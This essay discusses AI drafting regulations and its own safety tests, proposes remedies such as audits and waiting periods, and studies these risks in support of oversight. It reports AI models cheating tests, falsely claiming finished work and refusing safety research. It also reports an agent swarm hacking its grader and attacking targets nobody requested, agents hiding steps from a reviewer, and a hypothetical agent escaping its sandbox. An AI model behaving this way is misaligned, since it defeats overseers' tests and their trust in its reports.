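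HUD's tool already included part of this. *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), the guide for reviewers, describes a spreadsheet with one row for each section of the regulations. Reviewers enter their changes in yellow cells and explain unusual ones "as you would to a co-worker", and the model works the explanation into the draft. This is an easy way to collect reasons. However, under the guide, reviewers make major revisions and additions directly in the draft documents, so the spreadsheet would miss the most important changes.

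HHS could have kept a record like this for its body literacy requirement:

| Entry | What HHS would have had to write | What would have come of it |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Who decided that every program must teach body literacy, and why | HHS would have had an explanation to give the court |
| Legal basis | Which proven program the grantees would repeat | An empty cell, before publication |
| Draft | Whether a model wrote the passage or its footnotes | Nobody would need to guess from the style of the citations |
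| Sources | Who opened each of the seven articles | Nobody could have opened two of them, and three would have turned out to be in other journals |
| Approval | Who accepted the final wording | One named official to answer for it |

The second row would have helped HHS more than the fourth. Checking the footnotes would have spared the department some embarrassment, but the empty cell would have revealed the legal problem.

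Officials could fill in such a record dishonestly, and a signature on the finished document wouldn't prevent that. But each entry would have a name next to it, which may make people more careful than a general assurance that someone reviewed the draft. In the EU, the record would also support a ministry's claim to the human-review exemption.

Checking every source is practical for important documents. At ten minutes per source, opening all 450 references in the Education Accord would have taken one person 75 hours, or about two weeks, on a project that cost more than $755,000. Confidentiality is a harder problem, because officials need to be able to discuss bad ideas in private. A government could publish the sources and approvals and retain the prompts and early drafts for courts and auditors to inspect.

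US agencies may keep even less. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that the National Archives issued guidance in August 2026 under which staff who use AI for "personal convenience" don't have to follow the rules on retaining records. The guidance also covers when agencies should preserve AI material, but it offers no single approach for all of them, according to *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (Graham, 2026). Asking a chatbot to shorten an e-mail is presumably a personal convenience. If an agency treated asking for a definition of "power interruption" the same way, it could delete the session that explains why the rule leaves out batteries.

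## What are the risks when AI helps write the rules and tests that govern it?

A model that drafts a rule on AI incidents may be subject to that rule, unlike one that drafts a rule for infusion pumps. A model that repairs its own safety tests could affect whether its developer releases it. The best-supported risk in these cases is an ordinary mistake that reviewers miss, which could let a dangerous model pass. A model's drafts might also be biased, though the evidence for that is indirect. Deliberate sabotage would be worse, but the UK AI Security Institute found no confirmed case when it looked for it in four models.

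### What developers disclose about their own use of AI

AI now writes most of the code at two leading AI developers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said AI writes roughly 80% of his company's code and that it was hard to know how much AI hadn't written, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, coding agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour.

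These figures cover all kinds of code, so they don't show how much of the code that tests and monitors models came from AI. The clearest disclosure on that point is in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, where Anthropic wrote that its staff had used the model extensively to debug the infrastructure that was testing it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model (one with goals its developer didn't intend) "could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities", and warned that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

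Anthropic judged the risk to be low for two reasons. It thought models trained under its current practices were unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. But some of the evidence for the second reason presumably came through infrastructure that Opus 4.6 had helped to repair. Outside experts also tested the model, so the reasoning isn't completely circular, but the passage doesn't list which tests Claude worked on, what it changed or who checked the changes. An outside evaluator would need those facts to decide which tests to rerun.

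AI systems also grade some of the results that developers publish. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, with another copy of Claude judging success. In a second test, Anthropic asked various models what they would have done differently in 129 research sessions where a researcher had gone down a wrong path. In 64% of the sessions, a separate Claude judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice. Anthropic points out that it had picked moments when the human choice could be improved on, so the comparison isn't fair. Using Claude as the judge is also a problem, because models tend to favour text like their own. Having people judge a sample of the same sessions would show how much this inflated the score.

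Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised the card's alignment section to clarify, among other things, which tests it had built after training the model. This is useful because developers can't have trained a model on a test that didn't exist yet. A similar note for each test could record whether Astra or an earlier model had helped write it.

Anthropic also asks Claude models for feedback on Claude's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why. A model trained on one version of the constitution will probably approve of most of it, so its objections are more informative than its approval.

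### A reporting rule with one wrong word

Suppose a regulator wants AI developers to report serious incidents quickly, and an official asks a model to draft the rule. The draft includes this clause:

```
A developer shall report a critical safety incident
to the regulator within 72 hours of confirmation.
```

The official had in mind 72 hours from detection, but the deadline looks strict and the clause reads well, so it goes through. A year later an AI agent gets out of a developer's test environment:

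| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A monitor detects that the agent has reached the internet |
| 3 | The report would be due if the 72 hours ran from detection |
| 19 | The developer finishes investigating and confirms the incident |
| 22 | The report is due under the clause as drafted |

The regulator hears about the escape 19 days later than the official intended. During that time, other developers who use the same sandbox software don't know that it has a security flaw. The developer also controls the date of confirmation, so no report ever falls due if it leaves the investigation open.

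A rule based on confirmation is defensible, which is partly why a reviewer might accept it. If a developer's monitor raised 300 alerts a month and only three were real, a rule based on detection would make the developer send the regulator 297 false alarms a month. A better clause might require a short notice within 72 hours of the first alert that an employee considers credible, and a full report later. But the official will write that clause only after noticing the choice between detection and confirmation.

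### The argument that review can miss a tilt

The general worry behind this example has four parts:

1. Whoever drafts a rule or test shapes it through its definitions, defaults and omissions.
2. Reviewers tend to stay close to the draft in front of them.
3. A model may have leanings about how people should govern AI, either because it learned them in training or because it is pursuing a goal of its own.
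4. A draft can therefore tilt towards weaker control of AI and still pass review.

Drafting choices almost certainly shape rules. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, its threshold for AI research ability was whether a model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". If a model crossed it, the company was committed to making a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned goals. Opus 4.6 exceeded most of the thresholds on short tasks, but none of the 16 employees Anthropic surveyed thought it met the definition with current or near-future scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. Some thought it would already meet the definition with sufficiently powerful scaffolding. Whether Anthropic had to make the detailed case therefore depended heavily on how much scaffolding to assume, and that would be true whoever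 had written the definition.

The evidence that reviewers stay close to a draft is good but less direct. Psychologists have long known that people's estimates stay near a number they have just seen, even an arbitrary one. A lawyer who reads a rule clause by clause may do better than someone guessing a number. But governments in Australia, Canada and South Africa published documents that cited nonexistent sources, and a false citation is much easier to spot than a missing exception.

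Training may make the remaining mistakes harder to spot. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that training a model on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves those they don't. As an invented example, suppose a model's drafts contain 80 mistakes reviewers would catch and 20 they would miss. Training reduces the 80 to two but leaves the 20 untouched. The drafts now contain 22 mistakes instead of 100, but reviewers catch only 9% of them instead of 80%. The reviewers would probably also trust the model more, because they would rarely find anything wrong.

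The claim that models have leanings about AI governance has the weakest support. Panickssery and colleagues found that models favoured their own summaries, but that doesn't show a preference about policy. Slightly closer evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, in which Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four frontier models as coding assistants in an AI lab. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to engage with safety research. These refusals show that a model can respond to such research in ways its users don't want, though users can at least see when a model refuses.

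None of this shows that a model would favor a longer reporting deadline. A model from a company that campaigns for AI regulation might instead learn to draft rules that are too strict. A model trained on many of one developer's safety policies might also borrow that developer's definitions, producing a rule that suits that developer and inconveniences its rivals without being stricter or looser overall.

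The argument shows that hidden bias is possible, but not that it is likely. However, an ordinary mistake can get through review in the same way, even if the AI has no bias.

### Error, bias and sabotage

The word "confirmation" would be the same whatever had caused it, so nobody could identify the cause by reading the clause.

| Cause | How "confirmation" could get into the draft | Evidence that models do this kind of thing |
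|---|---|---|
| Plain error | The model uses a common legal phrase without considering slow investigations | Strong |
| Bias | Training has made the model favour lighter duties for AI developers | Indirect |
| Sabotage | The model is working towards less oversight and hides this | No confirmed case in the UK study |

#### Mistakes without any bad intent

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that AI-run safety research could produce badly misleading results even without sabotage. In one of their examples, a research agent names a test file `scheming_test.py`. The model being tested might see the name and learn what the test is for, which could change how it behaves. A human researcher would be unlikely to choose such a name, so a human reviewer might not think to check for it.

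Another concern is how developers combine test results. Suppose a developer runs five tests, each with a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is one in 100,000. But suppose the same agent wrote all five, and there is a 2% chance that it built the same wrong assumption into every one, causing them all to miss the model. The chance that all five miss it is then 2% or more, at least 2,000 times the chance with independent tests, even though each test looks just as good on its own. A safety report listing five passes would look very convincing in both cases.

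In most fields, people discover a mistake like this when something fails, and then correct it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a developer may not get that chance, because the first visible failure could be the release of a dangerous model.

#### Cheating to pass a test

Some AI behaviour is worse than a mistake but isn't aimed at weakening oversight. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures for impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples that it had finished. The rates on ordinary tasks are presumably much lower. Still, a model that edits a test so that its own code passes has weakened the test, whatever its goal.

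In at least one serious real case, a swarm of AI agents tried to hack the grader that was scoring them. The agents also attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The incident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Ball (2026) summarises an account of it by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

#### Deliberate sabotage

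Souly and colleagues looked for sabotage of safety research by four models and found no confirmed instances. This is reassuring about those models, but they are now several generations old, and this kind of test could easily miss rare sabotage. For now, someone reviewing an AI-drafted rule should expect mistakes and treat sabotage as a possibility that justifies keeping a model from working on its own tests.

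### What automated researchers can already do

Safety teams have good reasons to let AI help with this work. They are short of time, and a hurried human can write a bad test too. An AI system could also find the loophole in the incident rule within seconds if asked how a developer might delay a report. Anthropic estimates that an automated Claude review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website.

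The most impressive evidence comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave AI agents the job of reducing ten known failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

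1. An agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, then chose a method.
2. It wrote a short paper describing the method before seeing any results, so it couldn't invent a justification later.
3. Another copy of Opus 4.8 checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the benchmark's own questions.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it.

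The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. If a model gave acceptable answers 40% of the time before training and 70% afterwards, it had closed half of the gap:

```
(0.70 - 0.40) / (1.00 - 0.40) = 0.5
```

The researchers combined the scores using a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A method that scored 0.5 on two benchmarks and zero on a third would get zero overall, so the agents couldn't do well by ignoring one benchmark.

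For all ten failures, the agents' best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers also collected ideas for seven of the ten failures from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

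Chen and colleagues do not present this as a fair contest. The people had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while each of the agents' winning methods was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The researchers also excluded about 38 of 1,601 runs (2.4%) for cheating. In some of these, an agent had hidden a rule-breaking step from the automated reviewer.

A minor finding may matter most for the question of who should write the tests. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. The system's success therefore depended on having several good benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues suggest leaving the choice of benchmarks to people. An earlier Anthropic experiment divided the work similarly. People chose a problem in AI supervision and wrote the scoring rubric, and Claude agents closed 97% of the gap, compared with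 about 23% for two human researchers. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

### Judging what is worth doing

Writing a safety rule mostly takes judgement, and models do worse at that. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell a good proposal for AI safety research from a poor one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

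The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, while guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, the margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points either way, so even the best score could be luck. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree on 77% of the pairs. A more common way of calculating this figure gives 83%, though only for 50 of the pairs.

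Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions, getting 69% right. If those 74 are among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right, which is worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it. A model making the equivalent mistake with the incident rule would choose the draft that most neatly answers the official's request, even if a messier one would work better.

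Being good at other work doesn't seem to help much. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

The benchmark is a reason to doubt that a model able to write excellent code would necessarily notice a badly chosen definition. However, it measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong, and choosing research projects isn't the same as drafting rules.

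### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it could do about "confirmation" | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Readers learn that a model drafted the clause | Nobody has to act on it |
| Human-written core | An official decides when the clock starts before the model drafts anything | Covers only the choices that officials think of |
| Different model as critic | The critic may point out that a developer can delay confirming | May have the same blind spots |
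| Outside audit | Auditors try the rule on past incidents | Takes time, and auditors need access |
| Waiting period | Officials and developers get more time to check | Doesn't stop a new model from writing rules or tests |

#### Disclosure

Anthropic deserves credit for choosing to disclose that Opus 4.6 had worked on its own tests. Peter Wildeford, who writes about AI policy, agreed in a comment quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6*, but added that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight". Anthropic has since taken a similar view of the law, arguing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone is no longer sufficient and that governments need to do more.

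Outsiders also can't learn much from a general admission that AI was involved. For each important test, a developer could state which model wrote or changed it, whether that was the model under test, and who checked the result. The state laws on safety frameworks don't appear to require this, but it would take little effort for a company that already logs its agents' sessions.

#### A human-written core

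The official could most easily prevent the mistake in the incident rule by writing one sentence before opening the chatbot: "We must hear about a possible escape within three days of the first credible alert." The chatbot could then draft everything else, and a reviewer could compare the draft with that sentence. For a safety test, a person would first write down what the test measures, what score counts as a pass and what happens if the model being tested fails.

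This should help against all three causes, because the most important choices never depend on the model. But it can't cover everything, because a 40-page rule contains hundreds of small choices, and an official who doesn't know that confirmation can take weeks won't write a sentence about it.

#### A different model as critic

A critic model from another company should catch some of the first model's mistakes, but models from different companies also share errors. *TASTE* suggests that asking a critic whether a rule is good would be a waste of time. A narrower request, such as to list every way a developer could delay a report without breaking the rule, should work better because an official can check each answer.

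An official could also ask the drafting model to write the same rule for chemical plants. If the deadline ran from detection for chemical leaks but from confirmation for AI incidents, the official would have good reason to ask why. The difference might have an innocent explanation, such as more false alarms in AI monitoring, but the comparison would at least draw the official's attention to the word that determines when the deadline starts.

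#### Outside audit

Auditors can find what a developer leaves out of its own reports. Ball quotes a September 2026 essay in which Amodei says that Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, independently assess its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

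An audit is most useful if the auditors can see the code as well as the report. They could pick a few tests that a model helped write, build their own versions and compare the results. They would need to do this without relying on the same model, since Claude may just repeat its original mistake when asked to explain a test it wrote. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, so auditors may also have less and less time to examine each one.

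#### A waiting period

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a possible US law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace frontier development in general. The speed limit would make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger new model to help make later frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

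Anthropic has adopted a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research to improve future models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Amodei called this an experiment and said the wait may get longer. The Straits Times article presents the difference between 14 and 60 days as a sign of commercial pressure.

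In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates what such waits would achieve. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

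These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. The result for the longer wait also depends on the generous assumption that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Lifland supports the idea anyway, partly because it would give companies practice at slowing down.

A wait would help with the problem Anthropic described in the Opus 4.6 card, where staff relied on the model because they were in a hurry. With two or three months instead of a few days, people could read the changes to their tests, and outside evaluators could run tests of their own.

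But the proposal restricts only work on making future models more capable. As worded, it wouldn't stop a developer from using a new model to debug its own safety tests on the day it finished training, which is close to what happened with Opus 4.6. It also wouldn't stop the model from drafting the developer's safety framework or the regulator's incident rule. Lawmakers could close this gap by barring a new model from working on its own tests until people or an older model had checked it. The older model would make more mistakes, but people would have had months of using it to discover what they were.
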